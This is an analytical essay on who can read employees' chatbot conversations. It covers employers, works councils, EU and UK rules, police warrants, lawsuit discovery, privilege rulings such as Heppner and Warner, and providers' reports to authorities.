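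In January 2024 the Hamburg labour court refused a group works council's request to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT at work until the company had negotiated with the council. Staff used ChatGPT through a web browser, with accounts they opened themselves, and the company had issued guidelines on how to use AI. The court refused because OpenAI held the data from those accounts and the company could not see it. The browser did record which sites people visited, but the company and the council already had an agreement on browsers.

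This was an urgent ruling by a lower court, so other courts may decide differently. But its reasoning suggests that a works council would win if the employer bought workplace accounts whose chat logs it could export, or installed software to capture the prompts staff typed into their personal accounts.

A council can use this power to negotiate terms that no statute contains, such as allowing searches only after a specific suspicion, requiring a council member to be present and ruling out any use in appraisals. Such agreements can't reduce employees' protection, because the Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that they must comply with the GDPR.

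German employees without a works council still have some protection from the courts. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court ruled on the case of a web developer whose employer had recorded every keystroke on his work computer and taken regular screenshots. The company had told staff that it would log their use of its systems, and it dismissed him after finding that he had been doing work for his father's business. The court held that recording everything without a concrete suspicion of a serious breach was unlawful, refused to consider the evidence and found the dismissal invalid. Software that records every prompt employees type into a chatbot raises much the same problem.

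### Inferring emotions from what people type

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. If the ban covered typed text, an employer could not use AI to scan prompts for signs of anger or distress.

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work probably doesn't cover software that analyses only the words people type. The article containing the ban does not mention biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or physical behaviour, such as their face, voice or way of typing. But the act defines an emotion recognition system as one that uses biometric data, and its introductory text describes the ban in the same way. The Commission's guidelines from February 2025 therefore apply the ban to software that infers emotion from keystroke patterns, but not to software that infers it from the words of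 a text. Only the Court of Justice can settle the question, and it has not yet ruled.

The ban stops an employer from using AI to infer from an employee's typing rhythm that she is anxious, but not from using AI to find the sentence in which she describes her panic attacks. This distinction has some logic, because legislators were worried that faces and voices are unreliable evidence of what someone feels. But accurate information about an employee's mental health could harm her more than a bad guess.

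The GDPR still applies to typed text, and a conclusion that an employee has an anxiety disorder is health data regardless of how the software reached it. If she spoke to the chatbot instead, the ban would cover software that inferred distress from her voice. The Commission reads the medical exception narrowly, so an employer could not avoid the ban by calling the software a tool for detecting burnout.

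### Platform workers

The Platform Work Directive gives stronger protection to people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, including those with other workers and their representatives. They also may not use these systems to predict whether a worker will join a union, or to collect data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work.

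The directive's rules do not depend on biometric data, so they cover typed text. If a courier told a platform's support chatbot that she had had a panic attack, the platform would not be allowed to feed that into the system that assigns deliveries. The rules protect only people who work through a platform, whether employed or self-employed, so they do not cover an office worker who uses Copilot.

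Countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. On that day the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Workers in countries that have missed the deadline generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until national law contains it.

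### Proposals to cover everyone else

On 17 December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose similar rules for all workers. Its resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), recommends that automated systems for monitoring or managing staff not process data about workers' emotional or psychological states, health or union membership, or their private communications. It also rejects consent as a basis for automated monitoring.

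The recommended ban on processing emotional states would close the gap the AI Act leaves for text. The resolution would also let an employer process private communications only to meet a legal obligation or protect someone's life, so even the targeted search for the price list could be unlawful if it used an automated system and processed private messages. The resolution leaves unclear whether a chatbot conversation counts as a private communication. Its only examples are exchanges with other workers and their representatives.

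The resolution is not law, since only the Commission can propose the legislation. The Commission plans to address the subject in the Quality Jobs Act. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) includes protection from "excessive monitoring" among its aims, alongside measures on workplace safety, subcontracting, green and digital change, and enforcement. Pape's July briefing for the Parliament, *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026), cautioned that the Commission might not propose new measures in all these areas. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission had not decided whether to put them in one directive or several laws.

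Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that an employer can comply with privacy law and still set unreasonable targets or put too much pressure on staff. They want a ban on intrusive surveillance and on monitoring union activity, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026) proposes limiting the legal bases for processing workers' data and requiring an explicit proportionality assessment. An employer would then have to consider something like the Bărbulescu factors before it started monitoring, rather than after an employee sued.

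The Commission had hoped to adopt the act in early December but had not published it by 1 December. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a Slovak news report on unions' calls for the Commission to rework the act, gives 15 December as the expected publication date. The Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so employees are unlikely to benefit for several years.

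### The United Kingdom

The UK regulator, the ICO, published guidance on monitoring workers in October 2023. Under the guidance, employers should have a clear purpose, tell staff what they collect and why, and choose the least intrusive method that works. The ICO warns that monitoring messages can capture health or union data the employer was not looking for. It considers secret monitoring justified only in exceptional circumstances, such as a suspected crime.

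If monitoring is intrusive or continuous, the law requires a data protection impact assessment, which is a written analysis of the risks and of whether the employer needs the data. The UK government suggests that an employer interested in overall productivity could probably use aggregated or anonymised data instead of monitoring individuals. By that standard, a company that only wants to know whether staff find its chatbot useful would have trouble justifying keeping their prompts.

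The Human Rights Act, which brings the European Convention into UK law, applies directly to public employers such as councils and hospitals. It affects private companies indirectly, because courts and tribunals must interpret other laws in line with the convention where they can. Many disputes reach a tribunal only after a dismissal, as BT's did, and are then decided mostly on whether the dismissal was fair.

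The UK government accepts that employers don't always understand or follow the existing rules. Its consultation on workplace monitoring in England, Wales and Scotland, which closed on 30 September 2026, put forward three options.

| Option | What it would ask of employers | If an employer ignored it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Statutory code of practice | Meet set standards for explaining and using monitoring | A tribunal could increase compensation by up to 25% if the worker won a related claim, such as unfair dismissal | Workers could not sue over the code alone |
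| B. Legal duty to consult and negotiate | Discuss monitoring with a union or elected staff representatives before introducing it | Staff could take the employer to a tribunal, which might award compensation | More work for employers, especially small ones |
| C. Non-statutory guidance | Follow voluntary advice | No new penalty | Unlikely to change employers that already fall short |

Option A would give employees only a modest benefit. If such a code had applied to Jack Caird's case and BT had unreasonably ignored it, the tribunal could have added at most about £2,700 to his £10,926. An employee who kept her job after her manager read her chats would have no claim under the code.

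Option B comes closest to the government's earlier promise to make surveillance technology subject to consultation and negotiation. It would be weaker than the German system, because the employer would not need the representatives' agreement. It would also be difficult to apply to chatbots. A company might buy Copilot in January, when nobody thinks of it as monitoring, and in June start reviewing prompts with a feature it already has. The government recognises that employers often introduce monitoring in stages like this, and the law would have to specify which stage triggers the duty.

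The government stated no preference among the options and did not rule out doing nothing. It promised to publish a response to the consultation but does not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

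## Access by police, governments and courts

People outside the employer and the provider can obtain a chat log in four ways. Police can demand it with a warrant or subpoena, and an opponent in a lawsuit can request it as evidence. Intelligence agencies can use their own powers, which they mostly do in secret. The provider can also report a user to the police without being asked.

### Police and the third-party doctrine

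To get a search warrant in the United States, police must persuade a judge that they will probably find evidence of a crime. Prosecutors can usually issue a subpoena without meeting that test. Anthropic says in its latest report on government requests that a subpoena may cover a user's name and email address, while a search warrant may cover the user's prompts and Claude's replies. OpenAI discloses user data to governments only in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

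Police who know what a prompt said can also ask the chatbot company who typed it. In October 2025, Forbes reported on a US warrant ordering OpenAI to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts he had described to an undercover agent.

The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, but under the "third-party doctrine" people lose this protection for information they hand to a business. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in *United States v. Miller* (1976) and to dialled phone numbers in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), reasoning that customers take the risk that the business will pass the information to the government. If courts applied the doctrine literally to chatbots, the Constitution would not stop a prosecutor from using a subpoena to get everything a person had ever typed into one.

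Courts have since limited the doctrine. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), investigators had obtained about 27,000 of a businessman's emails from his internet provider without a warrant. A federal appeals court ruled that they needed one, because the provider only carried the emails, much as the post office carries letters. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended similar protection to a week or more of location records held by a phone company.

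The newest limit comes from *Chatrie v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a "geofence" warrant, which made Google search its records for phones near the bank at the time. The Court ruled by six votes to three that access to even a few hours of location data counts as a search (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). Okello Chatrie had opted in to Google's location history, but Justice Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Alito argued in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy in the data.

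There is a strong case for giving chats the same protection as email. They can be at least as intimate, and people keep them in the same kind of password-protected account. The usual objection is that an email provider passes a message on to someone else, whereas a chatbot user is writing to the provider's own software. On this view, someone who types a prompt about panic attacks is giving information to the company, as a customer does when filling in a bank form, rather than sending a sealed letter through it.

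*Chatrie* weakens this objection, because Google also received the location data and Chatrie had agreed to send it. The government could reply that a phone records locations automatically, while a user chooses every word of a prompt. Even so, the Supreme Court would probably require a warrant for the text of chats, because a person's questions about her health or marriage reveal more than a few hours of her movements.

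Such a ruling might change little for ordinary requests, since OpenAI and Anthropic both describe a search warrant as the typical way to demand content. It would matter more if another provider handed over chats in response to a subpoena. The justices also left lower courts to decide whether Chatrie's warrant was specific enough, according to *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A warrant for the names of everyone who had asked ChatGPT about a particular poison would raise the same question, because it would mean searching millions of people's chats to find one suspect.

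### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of the government requests they receive. OpenAI's newest figures, on its page *Trust & transparency*, cover January to June 2026. Anthropic's latest report on government requests covers July to December 2025, although the company updated its transparency hub in July 2026.

| Provider and period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
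|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content have grown elevenfold since its report for late 2024, though they are still rare for a service with hundreds of millions of users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the 75 requests for content, covering 84 accounts, but in response to only one of ten emergency requests. Anthropic supplied data for both content requests it received, which covered eight accounts, and for seven of the 20 requests for account details.

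These figures leave out chats that police find on a suspect's phone or laptop or get from an employer's archive. The total number of investigations that use chat logs must therefore be higher, though nobody has published a count.

### Orders from European police

Police in one country have traditionally had to ask the authorities of another country for evidence held there, which could take months. Since 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one member state send an order directly to a provider's representative in another, although Denmark does not take part. The regulation applies to providers that offer services in the EU, even if they store the data elsewhere. Providers normally have ten days to hand over the data, or eight hours in an emergency, and can be fined up to 2% of their worldwide turnover if they don't comply.

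A prosecutor can order a provider to hand over an account holder's details for any criminal offence. An order for message content needs a judge's approval and, with some exceptions, must concern an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The authorities in the provider's country usually receive a copy of a content order and have ten days to object.

The regulation may not cover every chatbot. It applies to services that let users communicate with each other, and to services that store or process data for users if storage is a "defining component". A chatbot that saves years of conversations seems to fit the second description, but the provider of a chatbot that keeps nothing could argue that its service does not.

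Under the regulation, investigators seeking data from a workplace account must normally send the order to the controller, which is the employer. They can go straight to the provider if they can't identify the controller or if approaching it might harm the investigation. An employer could therefore be the first to hear that an employee is under investigation, even for something unrelated to her job.

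British police can send orders in serious criminal cases directly to American providers under a UK-US agreement that took effect in October 2022.

### Intelligence agencies and China

In national security cases, the US government can use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to demand account details and content from a provider. It can also use a National Security Letter to demand limited information about a user's identity. Providers are allowed to publish only broad ranges for the number of these demands. OpenAI reports between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025. Anthropic, which reports them after a one-year delay, gives between 0 and 99 for all of 2024.

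China's laws give the state wider access, with fewer outside checks. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support intelligence work "in accordance with law" and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 35 of the Data Security Law requires organisations to cooperate when the police or state security agencies collect data to protect national security or investigate a crime. The agencies must first follow a "strict" approval procedure, but the article does not require an independent judge to be involved.

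China also has rules specifically for chatbots. Its 2023 measures on generative AI services require providers to keep users' prompts confidential and not to collect unnecessary personal information. But if a provider discovers someone using its service for illegal activity, Article 14 requires it to keep the records and report the matter to the authorities. Chinese law treats some political speech as illegal, so this duty covers conversations that would be lawful in Europe or the United States.

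These laws matter to people outside China who use a Chinese provider. DeepSeek, for example, states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data in China. The Data Security Law forbids companies from giving data stored there to foreign courts or police without official approval, so a European court might be unable to obtain a chat that Chinese police could read. The laws don't show how often Chinese agencies read chats.

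### The New York Times and twenty million conversations

A lawsuit can expose the chats of people who have nothing to do with it. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to train their models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced those articles. Other publishers brought similar claims. The publishers wanted to search ChatGPT's past replies for copied articles, and feared that OpenAI was deleting evidence whenever a user deleted a chat.

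On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, but not Enterprise or Edu. For more than four months, deleting a conversation on the affected plans removed it from the user's screen but not from OpenAI's storage. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides agreed to end it. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already saved under the order.

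The publishers then asked to see conversations, and OpenAI proposed a random sample of 20 million. It later offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant results, arguing that more than 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample in November 2025 and refused to reconsider in December. She accepted that even chats without copied articles could be relevant, because they might help show whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair.

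Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He distinguished ChatGPT users from people whose phone calls the government had secretly recorded, because the users had chosen to give their words to OpenAI. OpenAI had to remove identifying details before handing over the chats, and a court order restricts what the publishers' lawyers can do with them. These measures offer some protection, but a chat's contents can still identify its author. The people in the sample also had no practical chance to object, since nobody told them their conversations were in it.

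### Privilege and *United States v. Heppner*

In an ordinary lawsuit, the opposing party normally demands chats from the user. A litigant can also subpoena the provider, although US law generally stops communications services from disclosing message content in civil cases. OpenAI (2026) accepts such requests where the law allows and says it will notify users before disclosing anything, "where legally possible and appropriate".

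A user may be able to refuse to hand over chats that are privileged, meaning the law lets her keep them out of court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications with a lawyer for legal advice. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

Bradley Heppner, a financial executive, tested both. He knew that prosecutors were investigating him for fraud when he began using Claude to work out his defence. He typed in facts, including some he had learned from his lawyers, and produced reports on what he might argue, which he later shared with them. The lawyers had not told him to do this. When FBI agents arrested him in November 2025, they searched his home and seized devices and papers that included about 31 documents recording these conversations, so they did not need to request the records from Anthropic.

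In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read the records of Heppner's conversations with Claude. He considered the fact that Claude is not a lawyer enough to defeat the claim of attorney-client privilege. He added that the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their prompts and Claude's replies, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude for the purpose of talking to them, and Rakoff found this argument harder to decide. But because the lawyers had not told Heppner to use Claude, Rakoff asked only whether he had meant to get legal advice from Claude itself, which Claude tells users it can't give. Rakoff also held that sharing the results with the lawyers afterwards could not make the conversations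 privileged.

The work-product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own. Rakoff accepted that Heppner's conversations with Claude had later influenced the lawyers' strategy, but they did not reveal what the strategy was at the time. The outcome might have been different if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, because Claude might then "arguably" have been working as the lawyers' agent, as an accountant or interpreter sometimes does.

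The reasoning based on Anthropic's terms is the least convincing part of the decision. Email providers reserve similar rights to disclose messages, yet courts do not usually treat an email to a lawyer as public for that reason. The policy Rakoff cited also dates from February 2025, when Anthropic still generally asked consumers' permission before training on their chats. His decision concerned a publicly available chatbot, so it leaves room to argue that a business account with stricter terms is confidential. But the lack of a lawyer in the conversation would still be a problem with any type of account.

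### When an employer asks for a worker's chats

On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling, a judge in Michigan protected Sohyon Warner's chats with ChatGPT. Warner had sued her former employer, the fuel-equipment company Gilbarco, for discrimination, according to Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes*. Her lawyers had withdrawn, so she was representing herself with ChatGPT's help. Gilbarco had demanded everything concerning her use of outside AI tools in connection with the lawsuit.

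In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc*, Magistrate Judge Patti (2026) refused Gilbarco's request for Warner's ChatGPT material. He wrote that the request came too late, that the material was at most marginally relevant, and that it was Warner's work product. Gilbarco argued that she had lost that protection by sharing her thoughts with ChatGPT. Patti replied that chatbots "are tools, not persons", and that people lose work-product protection only if they disclose the material to an opponent or in a way that is likely to put it in an opponent's hands.

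Gilbarco got the same protection. Warner wanted two reports that the company's in-house lawyers had written after investigating her complaints, and Patti let Gilbarco withhold them.

The two judges ruled differently partly because the facts differed. The federal rules for civil lawsuits protect documents that a party prepares herself, whereas Heppner was a criminal defendant who had lawyers and acted without them. But the judges also viewed chatbots differently, with Rakoff treating typing into one as telling a third party and Patti treating it as using software.

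Later rulings have mostly followed Patti on work product. On 3 June 2026, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, a Texas business court privately reviewed a company's ChatGPT conversations and refused to order their release. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge sided with *Warner* and another federal decision and openly disagreed with a third. The next day, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she found that people do not give up confidentiality or work-product protection just by using an AI tool.

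None of this would protect most of what the employee with the panic attacks wrote. She asked about her symptoms before she had any lawsuit in mind, so her questions were not work product. If she later sued over her manager's treatment of her and sought compensation for distress, her employer could argue that the questions were relevant evidence. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the Supreme Court recognised a privilege for conversations with licensed psychotherapists, but a chatbot has no licence. Even records from human professionals are not always protected. In the same decision that protected Warner's chats, Patti ordered her to sign releases for the records of two therapists and a doctor.

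In a decision about lawyers who had cited cases that did not exist (UKUT 81 of 2026), the immigration chamber of the UK's Upper Tribunal remarked that putting a client's documents into an "open source" AI tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, which breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. It said that a closed tool such as Microsoft Copilot does not carry these risks.

The remark is a useful warning to lawyers but a poor description of the technology. ChatGPT is not open source, and typing something into it does not publish it. OpenAI also sells workplace accounts with confidentiality terms, while Microsoft offers Copilot to consumers. To make the distinction work, a court would have to look at the contract and settings instead of the product's name. Other courts can depart from the remark because it was not necessary to the decision.

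### The proposal for an "AI privilege"

In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor, and that society might need an "AI privilege". A broad version would prevent courts from forcing a user or provider to reveal what the user had told a chatbot.

The best argument for giving chatbot conversations the same legal protection as therapy is fairness. Someone who describes her panic attacks to a chatbot because she can't afford a therapist has no right to the confidentiality that a therapist's patient has. Some users may not ask for help at all if they fear that a court will read their chats.

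Ira Robbins, a law professor, argues the opposite in *Against an AI Privilege* (2025), which Rakoff cites in *Heppner*. Robbins argues that the existing privileges depend on a trusting relationship between people, and on a professional who owes duties to the client and can be disciplined for breaking them. A chatbot's provider has no comparable duties. It may use a conversation to train models or choose adverts, which a therapist could not do with her notes.

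A privilege would also hide evidence. People use chatbots for many purposes, so a broad privilege would cover a fraudster's plans as well as a patient's fears. It could help providers withhold logs from people who sue them. Altman made his suggestion a few weeks after the court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result.

These are good reasons to reject a privilege for everything people type, but they are weaker against a narrow one. A legislature could protect conversations in which someone seeks mental-health or legal help, if the provider does not train on or share them, with exceptions for crimes and serious danger. Courts would still have to sort protected messages from unprotected ones in the same chat. Even a broad privilege would only keep chats out of legal proceedings, so it would not stop an employer from reading a workplace account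 or a provider from calling the police.

### Reports by the provider

Providers report far more users to the authorities than governments ask about. US law requires them to report child sexual abuse material they know of, but not to search for it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 such reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children and received fewer than 800 government requests for user data. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports. Software found most of Anthropic's cases by matching files against known images, which means few of them would have depended on someone interpreting a conversation.

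Threats of violence are harder to judge, and the law gives providers more discretion over whether to report them. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) points out that American and Canadian law allow a company to disclose information to the authorities in an emergency but do not require it.

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people, including five students at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier without telling the police. O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Software had flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who found no "credible and imminent planning". After the police released the killer's name, OpenAI discovered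 a second account it had missed.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September. It alleges that the company's leaders rejected their own staff's recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. OpenAI has apologised for not alerting the authorities.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found the account now. In the months before her letter, the company had loosened its criteria for referral, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a method and a time. After the shooting, it promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular reviews of how sensitive its software should be.

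OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) sets out the current process. Software scans for signs of danger and passes suspicious conversations to trained staff, who may look at the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. The most serious cases are investigated further. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". For users who may harm themselves, OpenAI says ChatGPT instead shows local crisis services and encourages them to seek help.

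If the employee, furious after a meeting, typed "I could kill him" about her manager, OpenAI's staff would probably recognise this as a figure of speech and do nothing. But to decide that, one of them might have to read her account of the panic attacks as well as the remark.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a user to San Francisco police over apparent threats to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *The chatbot murder guide* (2026). The man had claimed to own an AR-15 rifle. He later told a newspaper that he had been joking, and police neither detained nor charged him. Anthropic could hardly have ignored the message. But in the same article, the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez warns that current models can't reliably distinguish a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm, so a low threshold for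 reporting could catch a novelist working on a murder plot.

The public can't yet see how often companies refer threats to the police. O'Leary committed OpenAI to working on "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement", but its transparency page gives no number for these referrals. Geist (2026) argues that governments should start by making companies disclose their standards and publish annual totals. This is a sensible first step, because a government can't judge whether a threshold is too high or too low without knowing what it is or how often companies apply it.

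Canada's proposed Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, would require chatbot services to be open about their reporting thresholds in crises, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. They would also have to interrupt conversations in which a user expresses an intention to commit suicide or seriously hurt someone else, and refer the user to a suitable crisis service.

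The bill would not directly order companies to report users to the police, but Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, an advocacy group that opposes it, argues in the Epoch Times that it would push them to do so. A company that risks a fine of up to 3% of its global revenue has a reason to report doubtful cases, and police could then read conversations without going to a judge. Neilson's prediction is plausible, though the companies already scan conversations and face lawsuits for reporting too little. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee on 5 December 2026, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts that the committee will start on amendments in the new year.

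### Who could obtain the message in settings (a) to (d)

The employee's choice of account and device changes whom an outsider would ask for her message.

| Setting | Police | Opponent in a lawsuit | Report without a request |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Workplace account, work laptop | Employer or provider | Employer, or the employee if she can still get it | Employer or provider |
| (b) Personal account, work laptop | Provider, or employer if it captured the message | Employee, or employer if it captured the message | Provider, or employer if it captured the message |
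| (c) Personal account, own phone | Provider, or a search of the phone | Employee | Provider |
| (d) Wellbeing app, own phone | App company, or a search of the phone | Employee or app company | App company |

Intelligence agencies could reach any of these copies if their country has power over the company that holds it. In setting (d), the company that supplies the app's language model might also briefly have a copy.

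When people use a chatbot at work, Anthropic asks government agencies to go to the business customer first where possible. The employer may then have to hand over an employee's messages. It could also have to produce them in a lawsuit with someone else. In either case, the employee might never be told.

A personal account on her own phone would not protect her from a warrant. It would keep the message from her employer unless a court ordered her to produce it, in which case she would know about the demand and could object. In setting (d), she would depend on the app company to object for her, and it might not.

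Her choice of account matters most if she sues her employer. Under the test in *Warner*, she could lose work-product protection by putting her notes where her opponent is likely to see them. A workplace account is almost exactly that kind of place, because her employer administers it. The same could be true of a personal account on a laptop that captures her prompts. If she wants a chatbot's help to prepare her case, she should use her own account on her own phone, and ask a lawyer first if she has one.

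## Notice and consent

An employer gives notice when it tells staff what it records and who may read it. An employee consents when she agrees to this and could have refused without being penalized. Consent requires notice, because people can't agree to something they don't know about, but an employee can receive clear notice and still have no way to refuse.

Suppose a company emails its staff that from Monday it will store everything they type into Copilot. An employee who objects could stop using Copilot, but she might then fall behind colleagues who still use it. Her only other choice may be to find a new job. New York's monitoring law requires employers to have new staff acknowledge a notice of monitoring, but an employee's signature shows only that she received it.

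*When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* describes a similar problem with AI agents that stand in for managers. Participants in that 2025 study worried that not all workers would feel able to refuse such an agent, and wanted staff to have a protected right to deal with a human instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported a survey in which 43% of respondents said they would probably or definitely let their company see their work messages to help it fix problems for staff. A monitoring notice would also apply to the 57% who did not say they would allow this.

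### The case for disclosure

Employers often defend monitoring by pointing out that they told staff they may read chats. This defense depends on staff understanding what that means and being able to use another channel for anything private. It is weaker for chatbots at work than for a bank that records phone calls. Disclosure works quite well at the bank because callers hear the warning each time and can visit a branch instead.

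Many employers have told their staff very little. In EisnerAmper's *Just 22% Say Their Employer Monitors Their AI Usage* (2025), a survey of US desk workers with degrees who had used AI for work, only 36% said their employer had an AI policy. But estimates vary a lot, and the figure was 86% in a survey of office workers reported in TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'*.

An employer's AI policy may also not cover monitoring. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work, 103 of whom had an employer with a policy on generative AI. The most common rule, reported by 47 of the 103, was to remove identifying details from prompts. Only 12 had to complete training before using the tools. None of the specific rules the researchers listed covered whether the employer could read the chats.

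### What staff understand

Nirschl and colleagues also gave participants eleven statements about how OpenAI handles data and asked whether each was true. On average, they got 36% right, which is worse than guessing, partly because "unsure" counted as wrong. Ninety per cent of participants wrongly believed that OpenAI guaranteed to anonymise their personal information.

People whose employers had a policy did slightly better, but still got less than 40% right. The correlation was 0.15, so having a policy accounted for about 2% of the variation in scores. Nirschl and colleagues collected their data around the start of 2024, when ChatGPT's workplace plans were new, and did not ask about access by employers.

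Two surveys from 2026 address that question more directly. DuckDuckGo's *56% of AI enthusiasts tell chatbots things they keep from other people* covers 1,944 US adults, including some who don't use AI. DuckDuckGo asked whether they knew six facts about chatbot privacy, including that employers can access workplace AI accounts. 43% knew none of the six, so at most 57% knew that one. DuckDuckGo runs a rival chatbot service, so it benefits when people worry about the others.

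Martin's *73% Fear Their AI Prompts Going Public* reports a survey of more than 1,000 people, about 72% of whom used AI at least monthly and answered the detailed questions. Half of these users were confident that their conversations with an employer's chatbot would stay private from colleagues and managers, and 44% were not. The confident users may be right that their employers don't read these conversations, but many of them probably don't know how much their employers can see.

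Martin's survey, published by a marketing company, also gives employers some support. Only 22% of users were uncomfortable with an employer viewing their personal AI chats on a work device, and 48% were comfortable. But comfort varied widely with income. More than half of users with household incomes above $200,000 were completely comfortable, compared with 15% in the lowest income group. People who can easily find another job may have less to fear from a manager who reads their chats.

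Short notices inside a chat get people's attention. In an experiment described in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed public policies with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Of the 494 who saw a simple label identifying it as AI, 97.8% remembered the label, while 79.1% of the 497 who saw a disclosure that it intended to persuade them remembered the disclosure.

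However, 29.5% of the 509 people who saw no label also said they had seen one. Some employees may likewise remember a monitoring notice that their employer never gave them. Others will have forgotten a real one, especially if it was deep in a long handbook they signed years ago.

### Using another channel

According to a survey in Fast Company Middle East, about 70% of employees rely on free public AI tools, while 42% use tools from their employer.

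But moving a conversation to a personal account can create a legal problem. In a July 2026 survey of 500 US workers, commissioned by a law firm that handles business disputes, 38% had put work information into a personal AI account, and 23% had pasted in material such as internal emails and memos. Almost two thirds did not know that this can sometimes break the law, according to KRDO's *US workers have put company information into personal AI accounts*.

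The employee with the panic attacks can safely use her personal account to ask about her symptoms. Uploading her manager's emails there is riskier, because they may contain confidential company information. Doing so might keep her complaint private but give her employer a reason to discipline her.

Opponents in a legal case can object to a person's use of a chatbot at all. Illingworth describes the case of Miss E Kaloudi Tsikni, who brought seven allegations of sexual harassment to a London employment tribunal. She had no lawyer and her first language was Greek, so she used ChatGPT to write her witness statement. The people she was suing cited this as one of their objections.

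### Asking less and hiding more

Even an employee who understands a notice may protect herself only by asking the chatbot less. Nobody seems to have tested this by telling some employees that their employer can read their chats and comparing what they type with what other employees type. The best related experiment is about a different kind of monitoring.

For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 US freelancers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator would help decide who got a better-paid second job. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they changed an answer to match the AI's.

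| | AI use hidden from evaluator | AI use visible to evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Workers whose AI use was visible relied on it less and made more mistakes, even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge them on expected accuracy. Their fear of being marked down for using AI had some basis, because when Almog later asked returning workers to rate one another, they penalised three extra uses of AI slightly more than one wrong answer.

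The evaluator in this experiment saw a number but none of the workers' words. Employees might hold back more if a manager could read their questions, or less in an office where everyone uses AI. Still, the experiment suggests that collecting metadata alone can change how people work.

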